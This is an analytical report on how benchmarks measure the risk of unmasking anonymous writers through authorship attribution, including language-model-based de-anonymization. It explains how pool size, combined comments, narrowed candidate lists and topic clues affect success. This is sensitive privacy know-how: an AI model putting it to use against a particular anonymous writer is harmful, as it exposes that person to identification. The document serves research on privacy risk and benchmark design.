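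When the system could abstain, its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, and it still correctly identified about 10% of the authors. Accuracy was lower, at about 12%, when the query was a whole blog and the system had to find another blog by the same person. Narayanan observed that accuracy declined gently as the pool grew, and he was confident that the methods would keep working on larger pools. The mixed group gives reason to doubt this, because its average is flat from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates but then falls by almost two-thirds by a million, as the pool becomes large enough to include other people with similar styles even to the distinctive writers.

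Recall in Lermen and colleagues' film test also varied widely with the number of films a user's two profiles had in common. At 90% precision, it was 8.5% overall, but 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for users with ten or more.

### A shortlist or a single name

Recall at *k* falls much more slowly than top-1 accuracy as the pool grows. In the model where everyone has p = 0.001, an average of ten wrong candidates outscore the true author in a pool of 10,000. The true author then almost never ranks first, but is in the top ten 46% of the time. The true author is in the top 20 more than 99% of the time, so the system could still be used to narrow 10,000 suspects to 20.

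The danger of a 20-name shortlist depends on what the attacker can do with it. Narayanan expected investigators to check the names by hand, or to obtain the suspects' login times from a blog host and compare them with the times of the anonymous posts. Someone without such information has only a list on which at least 19 people did not write the posts. With 35% recall at 20, a hundred searches would produce 2,000 names, 35 of them correct.

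*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports shortlists from much larger pools than *AIDBench* used. Embedding search first reduces the pool to 2,000 texts. A language model then compares the query with small groups of these texts, and the most likely matches in each group advance to the next round until no more than 20 remain. The researchers run five such tournaments with different random groups and combine the results.

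One test used anonymous peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that received between 27,000 and 75,500 reviews a year from 2023 to 2025. Nine reviewers submitted a total of 25 of their own reviews as queries. The system returned a ranked list of reviews for each query, and the reviewers identified which of those were also theirs. The top five contained at least one for 28% of the queries, and the top 20 for 44%. A random list of 20 would have contained one about 0.13% of the time, so the system did far better than chance. But 44% is 11 queries out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 63%, and the uncertainty is greater still because several queries came from the same person. Finding another review by the same reviewer also doesn't reveal the reviewer's name, since both reviews are anonymous.

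The same method did far better on blogs and e-mails. Among 15,000 posts by 1,500 bloggers, the top 20 results included a text by the right person for 94% of queries. Among 8,700 e-mails by 174 Enron employees, they did so for 88%. These pools are smaller than the review pools, but they also contain more right answers per query. Each e-mail had 49 others by the same person in the pool, so a random list of 20 would have included at least one of them about 11% of the time. Each blog post had only nine, which lowers that chance to about 1%. Plotting the three results against the number of texts would therefore mix up the effect of pool size with the effect of the number of right answers per query.

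### From ten candidates to 89,000

The clearest measurements of the effect of pool size come from experiments that change only the number of candidates. Lermen and colleagues did this with their LinkedIn test by drawing smaller pools from the 89,000 Hacker News users. The table gives recall at 90% precision, and its last three rows are extrapolations.

| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
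|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (estimate) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million (estimate) | 36.2% | 0% |
| 100 million (estimate) | 27.4% | 0% |

Between 1,000 and 89,000 candidates, recall at 90% precision fell by 13 points for the full system and 21 points for search alone. If everyone had been equally identifiable, a top-1 score of 68% among 1,000 candidates would have dropped to practically zero among 89,000. This comparison is rough because recall at a fixed precision differs from top-1 accuracy. As the pool grows, some correct matches no longer rank first, and the strongest wrong matches become more convincing. The attacker may have to raise the confidence threshold to keep precision at 90%, which also rejects some correct matches.

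Recall is much less stable at 99% precision than at 90%. At 99%, the paper's main results table gives 45.1% recall for the full system with 89,000 candidates, but the pool-size experiment gives 33.0% with the same number. At 90%, the two figures are close, at 54.2% and 55.2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference at 99%.

A few confident mistakes could be enough to cause the 12-point gap in recall between the two experiments with the same number of candidates. At 99% precision, the main result's 445 or so right names leave room for only four wrong ones, and the 326 or so at 33.0% recall leave room for three. If one more wrong match gets a very high confidence score, the attacker may have to raise the threshold so far that more than a hundred right names are lost before precision returns to 99%. The paper's 95% interval for the main result, 42.1% to 48.2%, is an ordinary interval for a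 proportion and doesn't include the uncertainty about where the threshold falls. The 12-point gap is almost as large as the whole loss in recall from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates at 90% precision. Measuring how a larger pool affects recall at 99% precision would take repeated runs at each size.

### Extrapolating to a million and beyond

To estimate recall in larger pools, the researchers fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the full system, the line is:

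Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about nine points. For search alone, the drop is about 14 points, and the straight line falls below zero at roughly seven million candidates. Recall can't be negative, so a straight-line decline can't continue indefinitely.

The fit gives equal weight to all six measured pools, although the smallest ones may be the least reliable. Recall was exactly 90% and 80% among ten candidates, and both figures for 100 candidates are whole percentages, as they would be if the researchers had run only as many queries as there were candidates. Refitting the line to the four pools of 1,000 or more gives 49% at a million instead of 45%, and 35% at 100 million instead of 27%. For search alone, the estimate at a million rises from 12% to 18%. Both fits assume a straight line, so these differences come only from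 the choice of data points.

Other identification research gives that assumption mixed support. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that the rate of correct first choices fell linearly with the logarithm of gallery size, and for one set of synthetic features it was below 15% at 64,000 people. For location and shopping records, *Expanding the attack surface* found a curve that required a cubic polynomial in the logarithm.

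Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, tested several ways of extrapolating accuracy to larger galleries on 476 curves, including some for faces, mobility traces and written texts. Fitting a straight line against the logarithm of gallery size led to large over- or underestimates, as did other simple curve fits. In one of their examples, a method identifies 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000. A straight line through those points gives 61% for a gallery of 10,000, while their model gives about 21%. Their model was typically off by about five percentage points for galleries ten times larger than those it was fitted to.

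Accuracy in a small candidate pool is a poor guide to accuracy in a large one. Suppose the chance that a random wrong candidate outscores the true author is 0.000001 for one writer and 0.00001 for another. Among 1,000 candidates, the two writers rank first 99.9% and 99.0% of the time, so it would take many queries to tell them apart. Among a million, the first still ranks first 37% of the time and the second almost never does. Estimating accuracy in a smaller pool from results in a large one is much easier. Zheng and colleagues show that, when a system scores candidates separately, researchers can calculate the expected accuracy for every smaller pool from the true author's rank in the large one.

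The estimate for a million LinkedIn candidates extrapolates to a pool about 11 times the size of the largest one in the data, so it may be roughly right if the added people resemble Hacker News users. The estimate for 100 million extrapolates to a pool more than a thousand times the size. Hacker News does not have 100 million active users, so most of that pool would have to come from other sites, where people write about different things and may reveal more or less about themselves.

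The system's shortlist of 100 accounts is another problem at that scale. Among 100 million accounts, the right one makes the list only if at most about one stranger in a million is closer to the LinkedIn profile. In the pool of 89,000, someone that distinctive would have had an average of 0.09 closer strangers, so search alone would usually have ranked them first. The 27% estimate therefore requires more than a quarter of the people in the test to be that easy for search to find. An attacker could use a longer shortlist, but the reasoning model would then have to reject more wrong accounts.

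Lermen and colleagues also extrapolated from their time-split Reddit test, using their strongest attack. They drew pools of several sizes, repeated the draw three times, and fitted a line to the results for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. Recall at 90% precision was 67.3% with 10,000 candidates, and the line predicts about 35% with a million, which they consider a realistic number for Reddit even after some filtering. Recall therefore falls by about 16 points with each tenfold increase, nearly twice as steeply as in the LinkedIn test. The line is fitted to only three pool sizes and extended to a hundred times the largest, and the researchers call it coarse and warn of large margins of error. The result gives reason to expect that a larger pool won't protect everyone, but 35% is too uncertain to use as a risk estimate.

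### When there are only twenty candidates

A score from a large pool can also make the risk look too low. Many attackers already know something about the writer and can start with a short list of candidates. Wen and colleagues mention companies' anonymous employee platforms and student confession sites. If an anonymous post describes a meeting that 20 people attended, the employer has 20 candidates, and the match prior is close to 1. A moderator may be able to see which accounts log in from the same place.

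The ordinary writers in the mixed group, with p = 0.01, were practically impossible to find among 10,000 candidates, but they would rank first 83% of the time among 20. Narrowing the pool increases their risk the most because the large pool protected them best. A benchmark with 10,000 candidates would give an average of 50% for the whole group, but the group's average risk from this employer would be 91%.

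A single fact about an author can make identification much easier by shrinking the pool of candidates. Narayanan gives the example of Washingtonienne, a once-anonymous blog whose author almost certainly lived in or near Washington, D.C. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 bloggers live there, and that each of the other bloggers has a 0.001 chance of outranking the true author. The true author would almost never rank first in the full pool, but would rank first 37% of the time among the Washington bloggers. If the investigator is wrong about the city, the smaller pool won't include the true author.

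These calculations assume that p stays the same when the pool shrinks. It will often rise, because the people who remain have something in common with the writer. Twenty colleagues may discuss the same projects and use the same jargon. If that raises p from 0.01 to 0.05, the writer ranks first 38% of the time instead of 83%, still well above the 5% expected from random guessing.

How much p rises depends on which clues the system uses. In the LinkedIn test, recall was 90% with ten candidates, but the researchers had drawn them from Hacker News users in general. If all ten had worked for the same company, the employer's name would not have helped tell them apart. A system that relies on punctuation and sentence structure would be less affected, unless the colleagues had also picked up one another's writing habits. To estimate the risk from an employer, researchers would need to test systems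 on small groups of real colleagues, because neither 20 random strangers nor 89,000 forum users resemble the people on the employer's list.

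## How much text the test supplies

A writer who is hard to find among a million people after one comment may be easy to find after fifty, because each comment gives the system more to compare. Benchmarks differ widely in how much writing they supply, and "text length" can mean any of three quantities:

- Words per text is the length of one comment, post or story.
- Texts per query is the number of texts the system gets from the unknown writer.
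- Identified text per candidate is the amount of known writing it has for each person in the pool.

The Blog Authorship Corpus contains about 681,000 posts by 19,320 bloggers, an average of 35 each (Sawant, 2026, *PersonalBench*, a test of how well language models imitate particular people). Sawant selected only bloggers with at least 250 posts or so, and the posts in that selection averaged 207 words. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021, *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*) tested a model called LUAR on groups of Reddit comments. The table compares these collections with an invented throwaway account, which someone opens for a single question or confession and then abandons.

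| Test | Words per text | Texts per query | Identified text per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN 2020 fan fiction | about 4,000 | 1 | 1 passage of about 4,000 words |
| Blog posts, in Zhang and Zhang's tournaments | about 200 | 1 | 9 or 10 posts |
| Reddit comments, in the LUAR test | varies | 16 | 16 comments |
| Reddit accounts split by time, in Lermen and colleagues' test | varies | 100 or more | 100 or more comments |
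| Invented throwaway account | 80 | 3 | from nothing to years of posts |

One of PAN's 21,000-character passages is roughly 4,000 words long. That is about 17 times as much text as the throwaway account contains, but far less than a busy forum user writes in a year.

### How evidence adds up

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a text points to a candidate. It is the probability of the text if the candidate wrote it, divided by its probability if someone else did. Suppose that a comment contains "whilst", which the candidate uses in 6% of comments and other people use in 2%. The likelihood ratio for that word is 3, so it triples the odds that the candidate is the author. With several comments, the ratios multiply:

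new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

This works only if the comments are independent, meaning that, for any given author, the content of one comment doesn't make the content of another more or less likely.

In a pool of a million equally likely people, the odds on the true author start at 1 to 999,999. If each comment multiplies those odds by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, every two comments multiply them by ten, so it takes 12 comments to reach even odds and 16 to reach 100 to 1.

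| Candidates | Comments for even odds | Comments for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 16 |

Going from 50 candidates to a million takes only eight more comments, so a large pool gives little protection to someone who writes a lot. In practice, some comments are more revealing than others, and a few point to the wrong person. If the exponent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.66, about 22% of writers in the pool of a million would still be below even odds after 16 comments.

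Comments on a single subject provide much less evidence of who wrote them. Suppose the first of 12 comments mentions the writer's dog, and the candidate and about a third of other people also have dogs. That comment multiplies the odds that the candidate is the writer by about 10^0.5. The other 11 comments are about the same dog, and each multiplies the odds by only 10^0.05. Together, the 12 comments multiply the odds by about 11 instead of a million. If the odds started at 1 to a million, a system that treated the comments as independent would put them at even when they were really about 1 to 89,000.

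Habits of style have the same limit. If one person in 20 always writes "whilst" instead of "while", comments containing "whilst" can multiply the odds by at most 20, however many there are. Raising the odds further requires different habits or facts, which is why 12 comments from 12 conversations usually reveal more than 12 from one.

### What a court would need to know

Forensic linguists who report likelihood ratios need them to be calibrated, meaning that a ratio of 10 should come up ten times as often for same-author pairs as for different-author pairs. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 pairs of each kind, and a certain similarity score comes up for 200 same-author pairs and 20 different-author pairs. That score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10, even if the system's formula gives 1,000.

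Linguists also need to validate the method under the conditions of the case. The test texts should match the disputed ones in length, number, genre and topic, and come from people who could plausibly have written the disputed texts. A method that gives reliable ratios for pairs of 4,000-word stories may be badly wrong for three short comments.

LUAR shows why a test has to supply as much text as the real case would. It outputs a similarity score, not a likelihood ratio or a verdict, so *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) added a threshold to get yes-or-no answers. The threshold was set separately for each collection, at the median distance between pairs of training texts. In Sawant's tests, the average similarity between different bloggers was 0.398 when LUAR had one post from each and 0.626 when it had five. A threshold that suits single posts could therefore accept many wrong candidates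 when the system has five posts from each person.

The size of the validation test also limits how large a ratio anyone can defend. If sixteen independent comments each contribute a ratio of 10^0.5, the combined ratio is 100 million. A test with a few thousand different-author pairs can't confirm a ratio that large, just as a test with 5,000 outsiders couldn't confirm an FPIR of one in a million.

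### The search for a minimum length

For years, researchers looked for the number of words below which attribution fails. Luyckx and Daelemans (2011), in *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, cite two traditional minimums for known writing per author, 10,000 words and 5,000 words. They warn that forensic work, which often has a single short text per candidate, would be less reliable than published results suggest.

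Their largest collection had far less text per person, with one essay of about 1,400 words from each of 145 students, all about the same documentary. They cut each essay into ten fragments of about 140 words, trained a classifier on nine and had it attribute the tenth. It was right about 80% of the time with two candidates, 51% with five and 11% with all 145, where guessing would have been right 0.7% of the time. Accuracy also fell when they reduced the training text, but stayed above chance. Accuracy would probably be lower on separate texts of the same length, because here the tenth fragment came from the same essay as the other nine.

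More text per author didn't guarantee a better score. The same kind of classifier got 51% right among 13 students with about 3,300 words each, but only 44% among eight students with about 9,000 words each. Luyckx and Daelemans suggest that the variety of the eight students' writing may be part of the reason. They had written on nine subjects, in forms as different as a fairy tale and an argument about smoking, while the 13 had written on only four subjects.

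Maciej Eder proposed in 2015 that a disputed text needs at least 5,000 words. Eder (2017), in *Short samples in authorship attribution*, lowered that figure for many texts and stopped proposing a single minimum. He removed one novel at a time from a collection of 100 English novels by 33 authors, drew 100 random samples of its words at each length tested, and counted how many samples a classifier attributed to the right author. For Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and many other novels, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. For John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, accuracy never levelled off, even with very long samples. For a few novels, including Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona*, the classifier never identified the right author at any length.

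The 2,000-word figure applies only to the query text. The classifier had whole novels by the candidates, far more than an investigator usually has for a forum user. Eder also drew the words from throughout each novel, so a sample didn't depend on the subject of one scene the way 2,000 words from a single forum thread would depend on the thread's subject.

Someone with an unsigned text can't know in advance whether it is like *The Ambassadors* or like *Catriona*. Eder suggested checking whether repeated samples from the text all point to the same person. He squared each author's share of the samples and added the squares, which gives 1 if every sample goes to one author and 0.25 if they are split evenly among four. For *Catriona*, the samples pointed to different authors, which would have warned an investigator not to trust the attributions.

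### Groups of comments

Because online comments are short, LUAR treats several of them as one unit. In training, the model takes between one and 16 comments by a Reddit user, reads an excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and combines them into a single list of 512 numbers. Training moves lists from the same person closer together and lists from different people further apart. Because the number of comments varies, the model learns to work with different amounts of text.

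In tests on groups of 16 comments, the right person was among the first eight results for 65.6% of Reddit queries. That figure applies to people with at least 16 comments on each side of the comparison. The throwaway account's three comments would be a much weaker query.

Sawant measured how much grouping a blogger's posts helps. LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with one post and 0.96 with five. If the scores are comparable across queries, an average of about 2,400 wrong bloggers in a pool of 10,000 would rank above the right one with one post, and about 400 with five. Even five posts are therefore not enough to pick out the average blogger in a pool of that size.

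### AuthBench and single documents

The largest recent comparison of text lengths, *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), uses one document at a time. Its collection has 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages, including social media posts, news and literature. For each of 21,002 test documents, a system had to find another document by the same person among 21,808 candidates. *AuthBench* compares 47 neural models and three simpler methods without training any of them on the collection.

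The table gives the best result for each length. Success at 5 is the share of queries whose top five results include a document by the same author. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts different-author pairs as often as it wrongly rejects same-author pairs.

| Tokens in the document | Best success at 5 | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 18.7% | 10.4% |
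| 11–100 | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| More than 500 | 54.3% | 4.8% |

As with AUC, a good equal error rate doesn't guarantee a good search. At an equal error rate of 4.8%, about 1,000 of the 21,808 candidates would be wrong documents that score above the threshold. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, had the best overall equal error rate, but a different model was best at finding documents.

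The rows differ in genre and language as well as length, and these differences overlap. The best success at 5 was 83.8% for research papers and 8.8% for media reviews, so some of the apparent benefit of long documents may come from their genre. Huang, Zhang and Cardie acknowledge this overlap and say that some leakage between query and candidate documents may remain.

Ten tokens reveal very little about a person's style, yet for documents that short the best model put the right person in the top five for 18.7% of queries, compared with about 0.02% for a random list. A simple comparison of short character sequences reached 15.7%, so much of the success may come from people reusing the same words or phrases. The documents are also in ten languages, and a system can often narrow the pool by ruling out those in other languages. The 18.7% figure therefore probably overstates the success rate for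 a ten-word comment on an English-language forum.

### Shared films

In their film test, Lermen and colleagues counted the films that appeared in both of a user's profiles and grouped users by that number.

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

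Users who mentioned at least five of the same films on both accounts were 14% of the group but about 45% of the correct matches at 90% precision. The chance of being matched is therefore higher than the overall recall of 8.5% for someone who discusses the same dozen films on two accounts, and lower for someone who mentions only one film on both.

The rows average out almost exactly to the overall recall, which suggests that the researchers set one confidence threshold for everyone. If so, precision was 90% for the whole group but may have been lower for users with one film in common and higher for those with ten. The count also doesn't reflect how unusual each film is, though a shared blockbuster is much weaker evidence of a match than a shared obscure documentary. People with many shared films had probably written more in general, so the verification model, which read both full profiles,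 had more to compare besides films.

The overlap in films reviewed matters more here than the amount of text on each account. A person could review 200 films on each account with only one film in common. That person would look very exposed by word count, but a system that relies on shared titles would have only one title to match.

### Activity filters

Researchers usually leave out people who have written very little, because a test needs text for both the query and the candidate. Leaving them out raises the score. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained LUAR on Reddit users with at least 100 comments. For their time-split test, Lermen and colleagues kept only users with at least 200 comments over at least three years. They also placed each user's split to make the smaller side as large as possible, and dropped anyone with fewer than 100 comments on either side.

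Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, and a system can identify 60% of the 1,000 most active users but only 5% of the other 9,000. A test limited to those active users would give a score of 60%, which is 12 times the rate for everyone else. The rate for the whole forum is 10.5%. Active users also differ from other users in ways besides how much they write, so adding text to a quiet account wouldn't necessarily make it as easy to identify.

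Lermen and colleagues also filtered the film test, dropping users whose two profiles had no films in common, since no method based only on film preferences could match them. If they had dropped one user for every user they kept, counting the dropped users would have lowered overall recall from 8.5% to about 4.3%.

The filters also affect the candidates. In the time-split test, everyone in the pool had at least 100 comments. An investigator may have only a short staff biography for one candidate and ten years of blog posts for another. The system is then much less likely to recognise the first person, even if the anonymous account contains plenty of text.

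### Years of posts, one text at a time

Tests that score each text separately have the opposite problem, because an attacker can use everything an account has posted. Suppose that only one comment in 100 contains enough to identify its author. A test on single comments would measure a success rate of 1%. But if the comments are independent, someone who has written ten of them has about a 10% chance that at least one identifies them, and someone who has written 300 has a 95% chance.

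Checking 300 comments separately also gives the system 300 chances to name the wrong person. If it does so for one comment in 1,000, about 26% of people with 300 comments will be misidentified at least once. An attacker would do better to combine the comments first, as LUAR does, so that a weak resemblance in one comment has little effect unless others support it. Combining them can also identify someone when no single comment would, because a city in one comment, a profession in another and an unusual spelling in a third may together fit only one candidate.

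AuthBench's scores therefore apply to someone who has posted one document, and so do the results of Desai and colleagues, who gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Both are likely to be too low for a person with ten years of posts under one username.

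## When shared topics pass for shared style

A person's texts often share a subject as well as a style, and a score alone doesn't show which of the two a system recognised. For example, a benchmark might have a hundred authors and twenty forums, each about a different subject, with five authors in each forum and no author in more than one. A system that recognised only subjects could narrow a gardening post to the five authors in the gardening forum and guess among them. It would be right 20% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing among all hundred authors.

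The same system looks even better at verification. Suppose a test has equal numbers of same-author pairs and random different-author pairs, and the system answers "same author" whenever both posts have the same subject. It gets every same-author pair right. In a different-author pair, only four of the 99 possible second authors use the first author's forum, so the system is wrong on about 4% of those pairs and right on about 98% of all pairs.

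This is a topic confound, a shared subject that lets a system succeed without recognising style. The advantage disappears if researchers control the topics. Some authors in the table now post in more than one forum, so researchers can choose which forum each post in a pair comes from.

| Same-author pairs | Different-author pairs | Accuracy of the topic-only system |
|---|---|---|
| Same forum | Random forums | 98% |
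| Same forum | Same forum | 50% |
| Different forums | Different forums | 50% |
| Different forums | Same forum | 0% |

### Fan fiction and fandoms

Researchers have known for years that verification tests can reward systems for matching something other than style. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification* (2019), Bevendorff, Hagen and colleagues traced sources of bias in PAN's evaluations and built a refined collection of texts to counter them. They concluded that the task's design could not guarantee progress in the field. Topic is only one possible source of bias. If each author's texts came from a different website with its own kind of quotation marks, a system could match the quotation marks. Kestemont and colleagues cited the 2019 analysis when they standardised punctuation and white space for PAN's 2020 task.

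PAN's organisers used fan fiction to separate topic from author. Many fan-fiction writers set stories in several fandoms, and the website labels each story with its fandom. The organisers took the two texts in every pair from different fandoms, whether or not the same person wrote both. A system might have to decide whether one person wrote both a *Harry Potter* story and a *Twilight* story, and the characters' names would not help. The training data covered 1,600 fandoms.

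The 2020 PAN test used authors and fandoms that also appeared in the training data. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2021* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2021) describes an "open-set" test that looks harder, in which every author and fandom in the 19,999 pairs was new. The table gives the overall scores.

| System | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.935 | 0.955 |
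| Runner-up | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Baseline: unmasking, an older verification method | not run | 0.784 |
| Baseline: four-character sequences | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| Baseline: text compression | 0.742 | 0.758 |

The overall score averages four measures in 2020 and five in 2021, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The organisers therefore ran some of the same systems on both tests and compared their c@1. The 2021 system from the team that won both years scored 0.917 on the 2020 test and 0.950 on the 2021 test. The 2020 runner-up's system went from 0.880 to 0.913. All but one of the systems they could compare did better on the 2021 test, which had new authors and fandoms.

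The organisers had expected the opposite. They asked whether verification across fandoms was "simply too easy", perhaps because fandoms differ less than their names suggest. If so, a high score across fandoms is weak evidence that a system could link someone's posts about tax law to their posts about a divorce.

Stories from different fandoms can also share themes. The organisers measured this with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and calculated how similar the two texts in each pair were in topic. Same-author pairs were more similar on average than different-author pairs. In 2020, topic similarity accounted for about 16% of the variation in the systems' average scores.

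That correlation doesn't prove that the systems used topic. Same-author pairs had more similar topics, so a system that recognised only style would also tend to give higher scores to pairs with similar topics. The errors are better evidence that the systems did use topic. When the organisers combined the systems' scores into a single verdict for each pair, the different-author pairs wrongly labelled "same author" had more similar topics than those labelled correctly. The same pattern appeared in 2021.

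Systems could still do fairly well without topic words. One 2020 entry scored 0.825 overall by relying on about 1,000 words and phrases that its developers considered independent of topic. That was well above the baselines but 0.110 below the winner. The two systems differed in many other ways, so topic words may explain little of that gap.

### When new topics resemble old ones

A test on new fandoms may still contain familiar material, which Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call topic leakage in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*. When they divided randomly chosen fandoms between training and test data, the training data included *X-Men: Evolution* and *Star Wars*, while the test data included *X-Men: The Movie* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*. The related fandoms share many characters and places, so a system that had learned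 to associate their names with particular authors could use the same associations in the test.

Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling, selects fandoms that have little in common:

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and the researchers average the embeddings for each fandom.
2. They start with the fandom that is least similar, on average, to all the others.
3. For each remaining fandom, they multiply its average similarity to the fandoms already selected by its highest similarity to any one of them. The result is its leakage score.
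4. They add the fandom with the lowest leakage score, recalculate the scores and repeat until they have enough fandoms. They discard the rest.

Multiplying a candidate's average similarity by its highest similarity keeps out near-duplicates. Suppose two fandoms are already in the selection. One candidate has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to them, for a leakage score of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Another has a similarity of 0.65 to both, for a score of 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42. The method picks the second candidate, although its average similarity is higher, because the first is almost a copy of a fandom already selected.

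Sawatphol and colleagues selected 70 fandoms this way and compared them with five random selections of 70. They split each selection into ten groups of fandoms and tested systems on each group after training them on the other nine. The average similarity between training and test fandoms fell from 0.84 to 0.78, so some overlap remained.

The researchers made one of the systems bad at recognizing style by hiding the most frequent words, which are mostly grammatical, and leaving it only words likely to depend on the subject. The table shows average overall scores.

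| System | Random fandoms | Dissimilar fandoms |
|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Text compression | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Topic words only | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2 | 0.671 | 0.648 |

The drops for the topic-word and text-compression systems were statistically significant. O2D2, PAN's 2021 winner, lost about as much as the topic-word system, but its scores varied so widely that the drop could be due to chance. The researchers attribute its low scores to the small amount of training data.

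The topic-word system still scored 0.852 on the test meant to expose it, possibly because the texts still shared a lot of subject matter. Some of the words may also have reflected personal habits. A writer whose characters smirk in every story, whatever the fandom, has a recognisable style, but "smirk" would count as a topic word in this experiment. Researchers can't cleanly divide a vocabulary into topic and style, so a topic-only score is an imperfect measure of how much a benchmark depends on topic.

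Topic leakage can also change which system looks best. Sawatphol and colleagues ranked the five systems on each of the ten test groups and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. Average agreement was 0.92 for the dissimilar fandoms and 0.86 for the random ones. Text compression had a better average rank than character sequences in some random selections and a worse one in others, so a developer's choice between them could depend on which fandoms were in the test.

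The improvement in agreement is modest. O2D2 came last every time, which raises the agreement for every selection, and only four other systems could change places. With 100 dissimilar fandoms instead of 70, agreement fell to 0.84. Selecting more fandoms means including some that are similar to one another.

### Setting topic against author

*The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) used a harsher test that reverses the connection between author and topic. In a minimal version, one journalist writes about politics and another about sport in the training data, and they swap subjects in the test data. A system that has learned only the subjects will name the wrong journalist every time, which distinguishes it from a system that has learned nothing and scores at chance. In an ordinary test on new topics, both systems would score at chance.

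The study used *Guardian* articles. When the topic changed, counts of short word sequences easily outperformed features from BERT and its later variant RoBERTa. Those models are now old and very small, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest, but the topic swap would work just as well on a current language model.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, applied similar reasoning to training, teaching models to recognise style from groups of three Reddit comments. As *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the design, two of the comments are by the same author but come from different conversations. The third is by a different author but comes from the same conversation as one of the other two. The model has to identify the two comments by the same author, and matching them by topic gives the wrong pair.

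The researchers trained models with the conversation control, with a looser control based on the wider domain of the comments, and with no control. They then gave the models an example and two texts to choose between, one in the same style and one with the same content in a different style. Models trained with the conversation control were best at representing style independently of content.

The control makes a conversation's topic a misleading clue to who wrote it, but it doesn't do this for topics that a person brings up in every conversation, and this limit matters for privacy. If someone mentions her greyhounds in a thread about mortgages and again in a thread about train delays, the model can still use the greyhounds, rather than her style, to link the posts.

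### How current style embeddings handle content

Style embeddings are meant to be similar for texts in the same style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models, including style embeddings and general-purpose ones, on 96 datasets. Some of these datasets came from PAN's 2022–2026 tasks on detecting a change of author within a document. *STEB* grouped the PAN datasets into an easy set, where topic could help a lot, a medium set, where it could help less, and a hard set, where it could not help at all. The table gives the AUC for four style embeddings.

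| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.583 |
| LUAR (one of two versions) | 0.868 | 0.736 | 0.611 |
| StyleDistance | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.622 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' model | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.656 |

STAR beats Wegmann and colleagues' model by nine points on the easy pairs but trails it by seven on the hard ones. STAR and LUAR were trained on texts by the same author without strict control for content. StyleDistance was trained on artificial examples built to separate style from topic. Anyone who chose a model by its score on the easy pairs would pick the wrong one for the hard pairs.

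Even the best hard score, an AUC of 0.656, would be almost useless for search. If scores were comparable across queries, a system with that AUC would rank an average of more than 300 wrong candidates above the true author in a pool of 1,000.

*STEB* also repeats the choice between matching style and matching content on eleven datasets. LUAR was right 11% of the time, STAR 14%, and Wegmann and colleagues' model 32%. The best model, a version of StyleDistance, reached 46%, although two of the eleven datasets were in the StyleDistance models' training data. Guessing would be right half the time in the simplest form of this test, so LUAR and STAR often chose the text with the same subject, and none of these embeddings measures style alone.

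Models that keep some content do much better at finding other texts by the same author in a large pool. *STEB* scores this by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct result is always at the top of the list and 0.5 if it is always second. In its four retrieval datasets, topic and author may go together, as they often do in real collections. The best version of LUAR scored 0.776. E5, a general-purpose embedding trained to capture meaning, scored 0.499, slightly higher than the 0.459 for Wegmann and colleagues' model, which was built to ignore meaning.

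### Why an attacker would use topic

Judging by the retrieval scores, a topic-controlled benchmark can understate the risk because someone trying to unmask a writer has no reason to ignore useful clues such as topic. Lermen and colleagues, whose system relies mainly on content, suggest combining it with stylometry in future work. In their time-split Reddit test, a language model discarded generic comments so that each profile contained only relevant ones.

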